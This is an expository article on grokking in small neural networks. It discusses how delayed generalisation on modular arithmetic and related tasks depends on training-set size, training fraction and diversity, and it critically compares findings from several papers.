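# How grokking depends on the size and diversity of the training set

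## What grokking is and what "more data" can mean

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network learns to answer every example in its training set but keeps failing on new examples of the same kind. Much later, with no change to the data, it begins to answer the new ones correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, after seeing it in small networks that had to complete tables of arithmetic. Whether there is a delay, and how long it lasts, depends heavily on the training data. Grokking does not occur below a certain amount of data, and it often does not occur when data is plentiful either. A "large" training set can also mean one that is large in any of several different quantities.

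### A table with ten cells missing

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 makes 7, which leaves 2. The numbers 0 to 4 allow 25 sums, which fill a square table. Ten of the answers are missing from this copy:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| 1 | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | ? | ? | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 4 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

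The 15 visible cells make up the training set. The other ten are the held-out set (papers also write "test set" or "validation set"), whose answers the experimenter keeps back to check the network. For each cell, the network receives the row and column labels and gives a probability to each of the five possible answers. Power and colleagues liken the task to a Sudoku puzzle. It is harder for the network than for a reader who can add, because the network receives the labels as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the labels shows that 3 is one more than 2, and five Hebrew letters would work just as well, so the network has to learn any structure from the visible cells.

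Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program takes a batch of visible cells, measures the error and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Here, an epoch takes three steps with batches of five cells, or one step with all 15 cells in a single batch. At a fixed batch size, doubling the training set doubles the number of steps per epoch, so training on more data can take fewer epochs but more steps. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measures training in epochs, while *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) measures it in steps.

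The network trains on the same few examples many times. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 113. Their training set held about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs (30 per cent), and they trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through that set.

A network has fitted its training set when it answers the visible cells correctly (in practice, about 99 per cent of them), and it generalises when it answers the missing cells correctly. Fitting alone guarantees nothing about the missing cells, because five symbols can fill the ten gaps in 5^10, or 9,765,625, ways, all consistent with the visible cells. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) makes the more general point that grokking is impossible on the overwhelming majority of the p^(p²) possible tables with p rows and p columns, because they have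 no rule to find. Even where there is a rule, a network can fit the 15 visible cells either by memorising each one or with a mechanism that in effect adds, and accuracy on the training set does not distinguish the two.

Weight decay often tips the balance between them. It is a penalty on large parameters, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write as an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

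total loss = error on the training set + (c/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network has fitted the training data, the error term can't fall much further, but the penalty keeps pushing the parameters towards zero. This favours whichever mechanism produces the same answers with smaller parameters. Grokking often involves weight decay but doesn't require it, since Gromov's networks grok without it.

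A 25-cell table is easy to print but probably too small for an experiment. Varma and colleagues point out that when there are few possible inputs, even a training set containing all of them may not be large enough to give a general rule the advantage over memorisation. Power and colleagues worked modulo 97, which gives an addition table of 9,409 cells.

### Whether, how soon, and how late

Training runs differ in whether the network generalises, how many steps that takes, and how long after fitting the training set it happens. A run counts as grokking only if the network generalises long after it fits. A network that fits at step 500 and generalises at step 50,000 has grokked, but one that fits at step 40,000 and generalises at step 40,100 has not, even though it took nearly as long to generalise. If a network fits at step 500 and is still at chance on the missing cells when training stops,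 then as far as anyone can tell it has only memorised the training set.

The data can move these answers in different directions. On a task described by So and colleagues, once the training set passes a certain size, extra examples delay both fitting and generalisation, while the gap between them stays small. More data therefore both slows learning and removes grokking in the same networks.

How long a delay must be to count as grokking is a matter of convention, so a count of grokking runs means little without the cut-off used. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sort runs by whether accuracy passes 90 per cent within 100,000 steps. If both training and held-out accuracy pass, they call the run comprehension when the gap is under 1,000 steps and grokking when it is wider. If only training accuracy passes, they call it memorisation, and if neither does,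 confusion. Song and Ye measure the delay from 99 per cent accuracy on the training set to 98 per cent on the held-out set, and count any delay above zero as grokking. In their experiments on division modulo 97, a delay of five epochs is about 50 steps. That is far shorter than the delays the word was coined for, and Liu and colleagues would very likely call it comprehension.

Across several tasks, the outcome of training depends on the amount of data in a fairly regular way. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the pattern most explicitly in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. With too little data, the network only memorises. Around a critical dataset size, it groks, memorising first and generalising much later. With ample data, it fits the training set and generalises at about the same time. Power and colleagues had already noticed that grokking was typical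 close to the smallest training set from which the network could generalise at all. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, likewise finds the long delay only when the training set contains few different integers. Nanda and colleagues generated fresh examples at every step for three further tasks and got no grokking on any of them, but grokking appeared when they restricted the networks to 512 or 700 examples.

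So the claim that grokking needs a large training set is incomplete, because there is also an upper limit on the size. Zhu and colleagues call their version of this pattern informal, and they don't specify how close to the critical size a training set must be for grokking to occur. That makes it hard to refute, since any run that fails to grok can be explained by too little data or too much. All of this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, mostly on artificial tasks.

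### "Never" means "not in the steps that were run"

Every experiment stops after a limited number of training steps, so a network that has not generalised by the end might have done so later. This is a particular risk with grokking, because a network about to grok can look just like one that never will. Power and colleagues gave most of their runs 100,000 steps. Their best-known run, on division modulo 97, would have counted as a failure under that limit, because it showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and came close to perfect held-out accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

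Other studies use shorter budgets, with So and colleagues stopping at 50,000 steps and Gomezjurado Gonzalez at 30,000. Some of her runs stay below 90 per cent accuracy throughout. Statisticians call such runs censored, because they ended before reaching the threshold and nobody knows when or whether they would have reached it.

Censoring also distorts averages. Suppose three networks train on the same amount of data. Two generalise, at steps 10,000 and 20,000, and the third has not generalised by step 50,000. The average for the first two is 15,000 steps, but the average for all three, if the third ever generalises, is above 26,000. Both So et al. and Song and Ye say that they leave runs that did not generalise out of their mean times. The omission matters most near the critical dataset size, where the fewest runs generalise.

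The critical dataset size has the same problem. It is the smallest training set from which a given network generalises. Varma and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues define it at convergence, when further training no longer changes the outcome, while So and colleagues define it as the smallest size they tested that generalises within the training budget. A longer budget can lower a threshold defined in this second way without any change in the network or the data.

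### Counting the data

The simplest measure of a training set is its number of distinct examples. For the table above, that number is 15, no matter how many times the network trains on each example. Each example in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's task is a single integer, so she counts distinct integers.

Much of the literature on arithmetic instead reports the training fraction, the share of all possible examples in the training set. For the table, that is 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Even this fraction depends on what counts as an example. The main network used by Liu and colleagues adds its internal representations of the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish their order, and they treat 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 as one example. By that rule, the numbers 0 to 4 allow only 15 examples. The visible cells cover 13 of them (all except 0 + 1 and 2 + 2), so the training fraction of the same table is 87 per cent.

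With a single table, we can't separate the effect of the number of visible cells from the effect of the fraction, because the two rise together. In the 25-cell table, raising the fraction from 60 to 80 per cent raises the number from 15 to 20. Separating the effects takes a second table of a different size. Addition modulo 10 has 100 cells, so 15 visible cells are 15 per cent of the table, and 60 per cent is 60 cells. If the number matters, 15 cells should work about as well in the large table as in the small one, whereas the large table should need 60 if the fraction matters.

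Song and Ye, for example, hold the fraction at one half and raise the modulus from 97 to 199, which increases the training set for division from 4,656 examples to 19,701. This does not cleanly isolate the effect of the number of examples, because a larger modulus also means more symbols to learn and more possible answers.

Neither the number nor the fraction measures how the examples are spread across the table. The 15 cells could instead be all of the top three rows. The size would still be 15 and the fraction 60 per cent, but no training example would have 3 or 4 as its row label, and every held-out example would. The training set would contain three distinct row labels instead of five. The number of distinct values in a position is the simplest form of diversity. An experimenter who picks cells at random from a large table will rarely notice it, because a random choice leaves few rows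 empty.

With pictures, the usual question is which combinations of features the training set contains. Circles, squares and triangles in red, blue and green make nine combinations. If the training pictures show six of them, the combination coverage is two thirds, whether there are 60 pictures or 60,000. A network trained on red circles and blue squares shows compositional generalisation if it correctly labels a blue circle, since blue and circle appeared only separately in training. This test is out-of-distribution, meaning that the picture differs from the training cases in a stated way. Labelling another red circle, drawn in a different place, is a weaker achievement because the test is in-distribution, or built like the training cases.

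Facts can be combined too. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two atomic facts, which are facts that the training data states outright: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Combining them gives an inferred fact, that Barack's wife was born in 1964. A network that completes this inferred fact correctly when it did not appear in training has generalised compositionally. The paper's in-distribution test combines atomic facts that were also used in other inferred facts during training, while its out-of-distribution test combines atomic facts that appeared in training only on their own.

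Wang and colleagues describe their training sets by the inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, which is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of atomic facts. A set with 1,000 atomic and 5,000 inferred facts has a φ of 5, and so does a set with 2,000 and 10,000, so a training set can double in size without changing φ. Adding inferred facts to a fixed set of atomic facts raises φ, but it also enlarges the training set and raises the share of possible inferences that the set contains.

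In some experiments, "more data" means more tasks. Addition modulo 5 is one task and subtraction modulo 5 is another, each with its own table and rule. Six hundred training cells might come from one large table or from forty small tables of 15 cells each. A network can learn at most one table's rule from the large table, but from the forty small ones it might also learn how to work out a new table from a few of its cells.

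## Tables of binary operations: how training time grows as data shrinks

Power and colleagues, who named grokking, used larger versions of the 25-cell table. They list twelve operations, nine of which take two numbers modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division, five polynomials (x² + y² is the simplest), and a hybrid that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. The other three use S5, the group of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, which always gives another of the 120. The table of products therefore has 14,400 cells, and one percentage point is 144 cells. The 30 per cent split in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), for example, puts 4,320 products in the training set.

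Power and colleagues trained the same small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on every table. It has two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. It reads an equation as five symbols (x, the operation, y, the equals sign and the answer), and only errors in the answer count. For each run, the researchers picked a set percentage of the cells at random for training and held out the rest. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, with a weight decay of 1 and up to 512 cells in a batch. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting parameters.

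Their division run fitted its half of the table in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to generalise. The second figure is an extreme, because they had switched off weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, also trained networks, of a simpler type, on half of this table. With a weight decay of 1, one setting reached 95 per cent held-out accuracy in an average of 860 steps. Training times can therefore differ about a thousandfold on the same fraction of the same table, so the effect of data on time is only meaningful when the rest of the training recipe is held fixed.

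### The price of one percentage point

For products in S5, Power and colleagues raised the training budget to 500,000 steps and recorded the median number of steps to 99 per cent held-out accuracy across seven seeds. When the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median by 40 to 50 per cent. Compounded over five points, training takes five to eight times as long at 25 per cent as at 30 per cent, although the training sets differ by only 720 products.

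Accuracy on the tables still reached 100 per cent across a range of training-set sizes, but took longer to do so with smaller sets. In most supervised learning, less data lowers the final accuracy. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell slightly as the data shrank, so the growing delay came almost entirely from later generalisation.

If training time kept growing at this rate at smaller fractions, ten times as many steps would lower the smallest workable fraction by only six or seven percentage points. The choice of training budget would therefore have little effect on the critical dataset size, at least for this task.

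Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential rise on every task where they could get the network to generalise. The delay was long near the smallest workable training set and shrank above it, and others have since found much the same:

- Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, reran the original code on addition modulo 97. Held-out accuracy began to improve only at around 40 per cent of the table. The delay was obvious at 45 and 60 per cent and almost absent at 75 and 90 per cent.
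- In the modular addition runs of Zhu and colleagues, the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500 as the training set grew past its critical size. Fitting took about 500 steps throughout.
- *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares training on 50 and 40 per cent of the S5 products, with a different network, and finds a longer delay with fewer products.

However, the fraction at which the delay appears can vary for the same task. Hu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on a simpler encoding of addition modulo 97. With 30 per cent of the table, the network fitted its training set after about 200 steps and reached full held-out accuracy at about 9,100. With 15 per cent, held-out accuracy was still near zero after 25,000 steps. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, chose 20 per cent for the same task because larger fractions removed the characteristic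 delay in their set-up. Song and Ye found that with half the table for division modulo 197, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. At 40, 30 and 25 per cent, some sizes showed a delay in all five seeds. Their definition counts even a delay of one epoch, so this is weaker evidence about long delays.

### Some tables need more data, and some may not yield to it

In experiments by Power and colleagues, symmetric operations, where swapping x and y doesn't change the answer, tended to need less data than closely related asymmetric ones. Addition needed less than subtraction, and x² + xy + y² needed less than x² + xy + y² + x. This may be partly because many held-out cells in a symmetric table have a mirror image in the training set. A random 30 per cent of the table includes at least one ordering of about 51 per cent of the pairs. To benefit from this, the network has to learn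 that order doesn't matter. Power and colleagues suspect that this is easy for a transformer, which can ignore the positions of the symbols, and that the advantage might be smaller in other networks.

Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, although division modulo 97 looks much harder to a person. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. Apart from the cells where x is zero, the division table is therefore a subtraction table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and renaming makes no difference to the network because the symbols are arbitrary.

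Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y did not generalise within 100,000 steps at any training fraction up to 95 per cent. Power and colleagues write that "some operations" failed like this but name only this one. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer for up to 300,000 steps and looked for the smallest workable fraction for each operation. The model needed 80 per cent of the table for a² + ab + b² and 90 per cent for a³ + ab. The paper gives no workable fraction for a³ + ab² + b, the polynomial on which the earlier networks failed. Yet the model generalised from 30 per cent of the table for (a + b)², which differs from a² + ab + b² by a single ab.

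*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar pairs, from a different type of network trained on half of each table. The network reached 100 per cent held-out accuracy on (2x + 3y)⁴ modulo 97, but only about 4 per cent when x² was subtracted from the polynomial. The proposed explanation is that these networks can learn an operation if it transforms x and y separately, adds the results and then transforms the sum. Subtracting x² breaks that form. These runs used only one training fraction, so they don't show whether more data would have helped. Together with the failure at 95 per cent, though, they make it doubtful that every table has a critical dataset size for a given network. For some operations, the network may be unable to learn a general rule, so extra cells would only give it more to memorise.

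Generalisation doesn't require a neat algebraic rule either. Networks generalised on the hybrid of division and subtraction, even though the operation applied to x depends on whether y is odd or even.

For tables the network could learn, the amount of data it needed depended on how Power and colleagues trained it. Weight decay more than halved the number of samples needed to learn S5 within 100,000 steps, compared with most other methods they tried. Random noise in the updates also helped, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, had to be within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

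They also tested training sets with errors, made by replacing the answers to some training equations with answers from others. Up to 1,000 errors made little difference, but larger numbers, up to 3,000, narrowed the range of training fractions at which the network generalised. The network still fitted every wrong answer, so when it generalised, it had learned both the rule and the exceptions.

### Fitting a power law

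Kataria set out to measure the size of each influence. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer feeds the next, with two hidden layers of 128, 256 or 512 units. They learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97 from 30, 50, 70 or 97 per cent of the table. Combining these options with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay gave 384 configurations. Kataria trained each configuration once, for up to 150,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step.

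Of the 384 runs, 28 diverged, meaning that training became unstable and broke down. Another 59 finished without reaching 95 per cent held-out accuracy. For the remaining 297, Kataria fitted the formula

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where T is the number of steps to 95 per cent held-out accuracy, H the width of the hidden layers, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training fraction divides the time by about 4.1, while doubling the width divides it by about 1.2. Halving the time through width alone would take a network 13 times as wide.

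The fit works by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log T = constant − 0.27 log H − 2.04 log D − 0.50 log η − 0.64 log λ

Each exponent is now the slope of a straight line, fitted by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual log T. The exponent for the training fraction has a standard error of 0.12 and is fairly stable. It is −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stays between −2.15 and −1.88 when the accuracy threshold varies from 85 to 99 per cent.

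T is the time a run takes to generalise, not the delay between fitting the training set and generalising. Kataria counts any run that passes the threshold as grokking, even if it had fitted the training set only 100 steps earlier. The law therefore covers many runs that Liu and colleagues would call comprehension.

Kataria concludes that data matters far more than the size of the network. The exponents alone exaggerate the relative importance of data, because a training fraction of 70 per cent cannot be doubled, whereas weight decay varied thirtyfold in these runs. Over the ranges that Kataria tested, the formula predicts that training time changes about 11-fold with the training fraction, slightly more than the 9-fold change with weight decay. The change is about 5-fold with the learning rate and 1.5-fold with width.

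The weak effect of width may also be particular to these networks. In Song and Ye's transformers, the number of epochs needed to generalise is roughly proportional to the parameter count to the power −1.11, so doubling the parameters more than halves the time. Kataria's largest networks have nearly ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but by the formula they generalise only 1.5 times as fast. The two studies agree more closely on weight decay, for which Song and Ye find an exponent of −0.51.

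### Eight per cent or forty-five

Both studies find that less data means slower generalisation, but they disagree about how much slower. Going from 27 to 26 per cent of the table, Kataria's formula multiplies the time by (27/26)^2.04, or 1.08. Power and colleagues measured a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 for a step of that size. Over several points, the gap widens:

| Change in training fraction | Time multiplies by, in Kataria's formula | Time multiplies by, at the rate of Power and colleagues for S5 |
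|---|---|---|
| 27% to 26% | 1.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 30% to 25% | 1.45 | 5.4 to 7.6 |

A power law would need an exponent of about −9 to −11, instead of −2, to match the S5 figures at this point. Counting epochs instead of steps would make the S5 increase slightly larger, so the unit of time does not explain the difference.

The tasks and the networks differ, and either difference could account for some of the gap. A transformer learned S5 products, which depend on the order of the two rearrangements. Kataria's perceptrons learned modular addition and division, and Kataria notes that the exponents may not carry over to transformers. None of the experiments described here runs both networks on both tasks, so they can't show how much each difference contributes.

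The choice of fractions probably matters as well. Kataria's lowest is 30 per cent, so the comparison at 27 per cent takes the formula outside its data. With only four fractions, the fit mostly reflects large differences, such as that between 30 and 97 per cent, and could easily miss a sharp rise just above the smallest workable fraction. The S5 rate can't hold over the whole range either. If training time grew by 40 per cent for each percentage point of data removed, a network with 30 per cent of the table would take about six billion times as long as one with 97 per cent.

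A curve that is gentle when data is plentiful and steep near a threshold would fit both observations. Suppose, as an illustration, that training time varies as 1/(D − 21)², with D in per cent. Reducing D from 27 to 26 per cent then increases the time by 44 per cent, while reducing it from 90 to 89 per cent increases the time by only 3 per cent. A plain power law in D has no such threshold, so it gives a finite time for every fraction above zero, even for a training set of a few cells.

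Kataria's own reruns are weak evidence of such steepening. For division with a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.003, the average time was 860 steps with half the table and a weight decay of 1, and 11,060 steps with 30 per cent of the table and a weight decay of 0.3. The ratio between the two times was nearly 13, compared with about 6 under the formula. But weight decay changed along with the data, and the formula is often off by a factor of 1.5 or more, so this one comparison isn't enough to tell whether the steepening is real.

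Leaving out the 59 failed runs could also flatten the curve, if most of them occurred at low training fractions. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which can include censored runs, to all 356 completed runs. The effects had the same directions in this model, but Kataria reports no new exponent for the training fraction.

Pooling so many settings may also hide some of the steepness. When Kataria added terms for pairs of influences, data had a stronger effect at low learning rates and weak weight decay. Kataria reads the term for data and learning rate as a sign that a higher learning rate helps more when data is plentiful, but the term's positive sign in the fitted equation means that it helps less. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest of Kataria's four and the one at which this version of the formula gives data the largest effect.

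### How far to trust the formula

The simple formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in log T among the runs that generalised (R² = 0.73). Adding the paired terms raises this to 82 per cent. To test the larger model, Kataria left out all the runs at one training fraction, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing times. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was off by a factor of more than 2.65. The model can therefore distinguish hundreds of steps from tens of thousands, but it is too imprecise to estimate the effect of changing the training fraction by one percentage point.

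Individual runs would not reveal so small a change either, since almost every configuration had only one seed. Kataria reran ten of them with five seeds each and found a median spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8 per cent, which is as large as the predicted effect of going from 27 to 26 per cent. The text gives 18 per cent as the largest spread, but the accompanying table lists 68 per cent for one setting, in which one of the five seeds never generalised.

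Kataria also proposes a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which generalisation is "structurally suppressed" however long training lasts. The counts do not support this. Of the 384 configurations, 192 had a weight decay of 1 or 3 and 192 had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. Even if all of the first group generalised, they would account for only 192 of the 297 successes, so at least 105 of the 192 configurations below the supposed boundary also generalised. One setting with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised with all five seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average. Power and colleagues' division run generalised with no weight decay, though it took far longer than Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps. Weak weight decay makes generalisation slower and, in Kataria's runs, less likely within the budget.

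## Addition with learned positions: when the examples determine the rule

When the training set is close to the smallest that works, removing a few examples can multiply the training time. Liu and colleagues explain why, using a network so simple that a reader can work out by hand what each example contributes. The network learns to add pairs of numbers from 0 to p − 1, without a modulus.

The network gives each number k a position Eₖ, a vector that starts out random and changes during training (papers call it an embedding). To add i and j, the network adds their two vectors. A decoder, which is a small multilayer perceptron, turns the result into an answer:

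(i, j) → Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

Since the order of the two vectors makes no difference, ten numbers give 55 pairs instead of 100.

### From shared sums to a straight line

Suppose the training set contains two pairs with the same sum, so that i + j = m + n. If the network has fitted its training set perfectly, the decoder gives the same output for both pairs. Liu and colleagues also assume that an ideal decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. The two inputs must then be equal:

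Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ

This makes the four positions the corners of a parallelogram, with i opposite j and m opposite n. In a fitted network, two training pairs with different sums cannot produce the same vector, because the decoder would give both the same answer and get at least one wrong.

Parallelograms let the network add pairs of numbers that are not in the training set. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set, 5 + 9 is not, and other examples have forced the positions of 5, 9, 6 and 8 into a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same vector for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it outputs 14.

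Adding a number to itself, as in 1 + 1, gives a flattened parallelogram. The equation 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 implies E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, which puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2. With enough equations of both kinds, all the numbers must be evenly spaced on a line, Eₖ = a + kb. The equations don't determine the starting point a or the spacing b, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves every equation true.

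In one dimension, p numbers start with p degrees of freedom, and each independent equation removes one. Liu and colleagues call the number of remaining degrees of freedom n₀. When n₀ is 2, the training set has fixed the line. When n₀ is larger, at least one of the p numbers can still move without violating any equation.

They score the positions that a network learns with a representation quality index (RQI), the number of parallelograms present divided by the number that addition allows. For ten numbers, addition allows 70 parallelograms. Evenly spaced numbers on a line score 1, and random positions almost always score 0.

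### Same size, different outcome

The numbers 0 to 3 form ten pairs and allow three parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Take (0,2), (1,1), (1,3), (2,2) and (1,2) as the training set. Two sums occur twice, which gives two equations:

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁
E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

Adding these equations and cancelling E₁ + E₂ from both sides leaves E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂. The unseen pair (0,3) therefore produces the same vector as (1,2), which is in the training set, so the network has to output 3.

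Five other pairs have no sums in common and fix nothing:

| | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | (0,2), (1,1), (1,3), (2,2), (1,2) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,3) |
| Different sums | 3 | 5 |
| Independent equations | 2 | 0 |
| Degrees of freedom left (n₀) | 2 | 4 |
| Answer to 0 + 3 | must be 3 | undetermined |

Both sets cover half the pairs, include all four numbers, and contain 1 + 2. In both, 0 + 3 is the only held-out pair whose answer appears in training. The second set has more varied answers but is the worse training set, because the equations come from repeated sums and it has fewer repeats.

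The contrast is larger with ten numbers. The ten pairs that add up to 8 or 9 are enough to determine the whole line, but the 47 pairs consisting of every pair without a 9, plus 8 + 9 and 9 + 9, are not enough. No other pairs add up to 17 or 18, so no equation involves E₉, and the network has no basis for answering the eight missing pairs, from 0 + 9 to 7 + 9.

### Why the threshold is near 40 per cent

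Random training sets are rarely this lopsided, so their size predicts the outcome fairly well. For ten numbers, Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a unique line rises sharply when the training set contains around 40 per cent of the data, or 22 pairs. They then trained networks on different fractions of the data and recorded how many steps the RQI took to pass 0.95, stopping at 10,000 steps. The transition came at about the same fraction.

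Counting equations gives nearly the same figure. Each equation comes from matching a training pair with an earlier pair that has the same sum, so the first pair with each sum adds none. This means m pairs with s different sums yield at most m − s independent equations, and ten numbers require eight. Twenty random pairs cover 13 different sums on average, which leaves at most seven equations. Twenty-two pairs cover 13.7, which leaves at most 8.3.

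For ordinary addition, a unique line is not enough for perfect generalisation, although Liu and colleagues say it would be. The decoder cannot output a sum that never occurred in training, and their own formula for predicted accuracy counts pairs with such a sum as wrong. Covering all 19 sums and still getting eight equations takes at least 27 pairs, or 49 per cent of the data. The 40 per cent threshold is therefore for arranging the numbers correctly, and full accuracy needs somewhat more data.

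### Why more data shortens the wait

To predict how long the line takes to form, Liu and colleagues replace the real training process with a simpler one, in which the positions move so as to reduce an "effective loss":

effective loss = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over the training parallelograms ÷ sum of all |Eₖ|²

The numerator measures how far the parallelograms are from closing. Because of the division, shrinking the positions towards zero doesn't by itself reduce the loss.

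Under this rule, the positions follow a linear equation, dR/dt = −HR, where R lists the positions and H is a matrix that depends on the training set. Any starting arrangement is a mixture of p patterns (the eigenvectors of H), and each pattern fades as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, so their patterns, the shift and the stretch, never fade. The third-smallest, λ₃, is the rate at which the slowest remaining departure from the line fades. Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate, and the predicted time is proportional to 1/λ₃. If λ₃ is also zero, a third pattern persists and the line never forms.

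For the first training set above, λ₃ is 2 (with the sum of the squared positions set to 1). Adding 0 + 3 to the training set raises λ₃ to 4, which halves the predicted time, although the other five pairs already implied the answer to 0 + 3. Above the threshold, more examples speed up learning even when they add no new information about the rule.

In the calculations for ten numbers, λ₃ was zero with high probability when the training set held less than about 40 per cent of the data, and above that it increased on average with the size of the training set. Two training sets of the same size can have different rates, so dataset size determines only a distribution of times. The trained networks followed the predicted trend only roughly, perhaps because the theory leaves out the decoder's learning. Both the prediction and the measurement concern the time until the line forms, not the delay after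 fitting the training set.

### Where the argument stops

The network adds the two vectors because its designers built that in. For tables where the order of the symbols matters, Liu and colleagues gave each symbol a matrix and built in matrix multiplication instead. Deriving a new parallelogram then requires three known ones, instead of the two needed for addition. For the six rearrangements of three objects, which have 36 products, the threshold was about 50 per cent.

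Real decoders also fall short of the ideal one. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six pairs of the numbers 0 to 3 that imply the full line. Depending on the training settings and random seed, the networks learned either the full line or one of the weaker arrangements, and every possible weaker arrangement appeared. Networks can also generalise better than their RQI suggests. In one run with 11 numbers in two dimensions, they report an RQI of only 0.6 but 90 per cent held-out accuracy. With many dimensions, a network might generalise with an RQI near zero if its decoder ignores the disordered dimensions.

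The restriction to ordinary addition matters most, because nearly all grokking experiments on arithmetic use a modulus. Modulo 3, 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 gives E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, and 0 + 1 = 2 + 2 gives E₀ + E₁ = 2E₂. Subtracting gives E₁ = E₂, so E₀ must be the same too. If all three numbers have the same vector, the network can't tell any sums apart. A network that learns modular addition must therefore break the rule that equal answers need equal vectors.

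Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, and the positions it learned for the numbers formed a circle when it generalised. On a circle, pairs with the same answer produce vectors that lie along one line through the centre but differ in length, so the decoder has to ignore the length. Liu and colleagues suggest widening the definition of a parallelogram to allow for this, but their 40 per cent calculation doesn't cover it. The theory also doesn't explain semi-grokking, the delayed but only partial generalisation that Varma and colleagues demonstrated.

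Evidence from modular addition supports the broader idea that generalisation depends on learned positions. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), freezing the positions at their random starting values suppressed grokking.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, also compared training sets of equal size, using a full transformer trained on half the table for addition modulo 97. The network grokked when the half was random. When they split the table so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. A random half contains at least one ordering of about 75 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for the symmetric half.

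Tian and colleagues varied this coverage in two ways. With random splits, a clear grokking curve appeared at 70 per cent coverage but not at 64 per cent. When they held the training set at half the table and changed how many mirror pairs stayed together, the curve appeared at 68 per cent but not at 65 per cent. Coverage of unordered pairs predicted the outcome better than the number of examples did. But these runs used no weight decay and stopped after 150,000 steps, so the symmetric split may have slowed generalisation rather than prevented it.

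*GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) extends the counting argument from addition to relations such as "less than". Thirty elements have 30! possible orders, so identifying one takes about 108 yes-or-no answers. Each training example gives at most one answer, so the network needs at least 108 of the 900 pairs, or 12 per cent. Many examples give less information than that. If a network has already learned the order of 0 to 4, learning that 4 < 5 also settles how 0, 1, 2 and 3 compare with 5. Once it has learned the comparisons between neighbours, 0 < 9 adds nothing. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose at training sets somewhat larger than this minimum, and the gap was smallest for decoders whose structure already suited the relation.

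### Four outcomes from the same 45 pairs

The training set limits what a network can infer, but the training settings determine how much of that it learns and when. Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 45 of the 55 pairs, well above the threshold, and varied the decoder's weight decay and the learning rates of the positions and the decoder. Across these settings, all four of their phases appeared: comprehension, grokking, memorisation and confusion.

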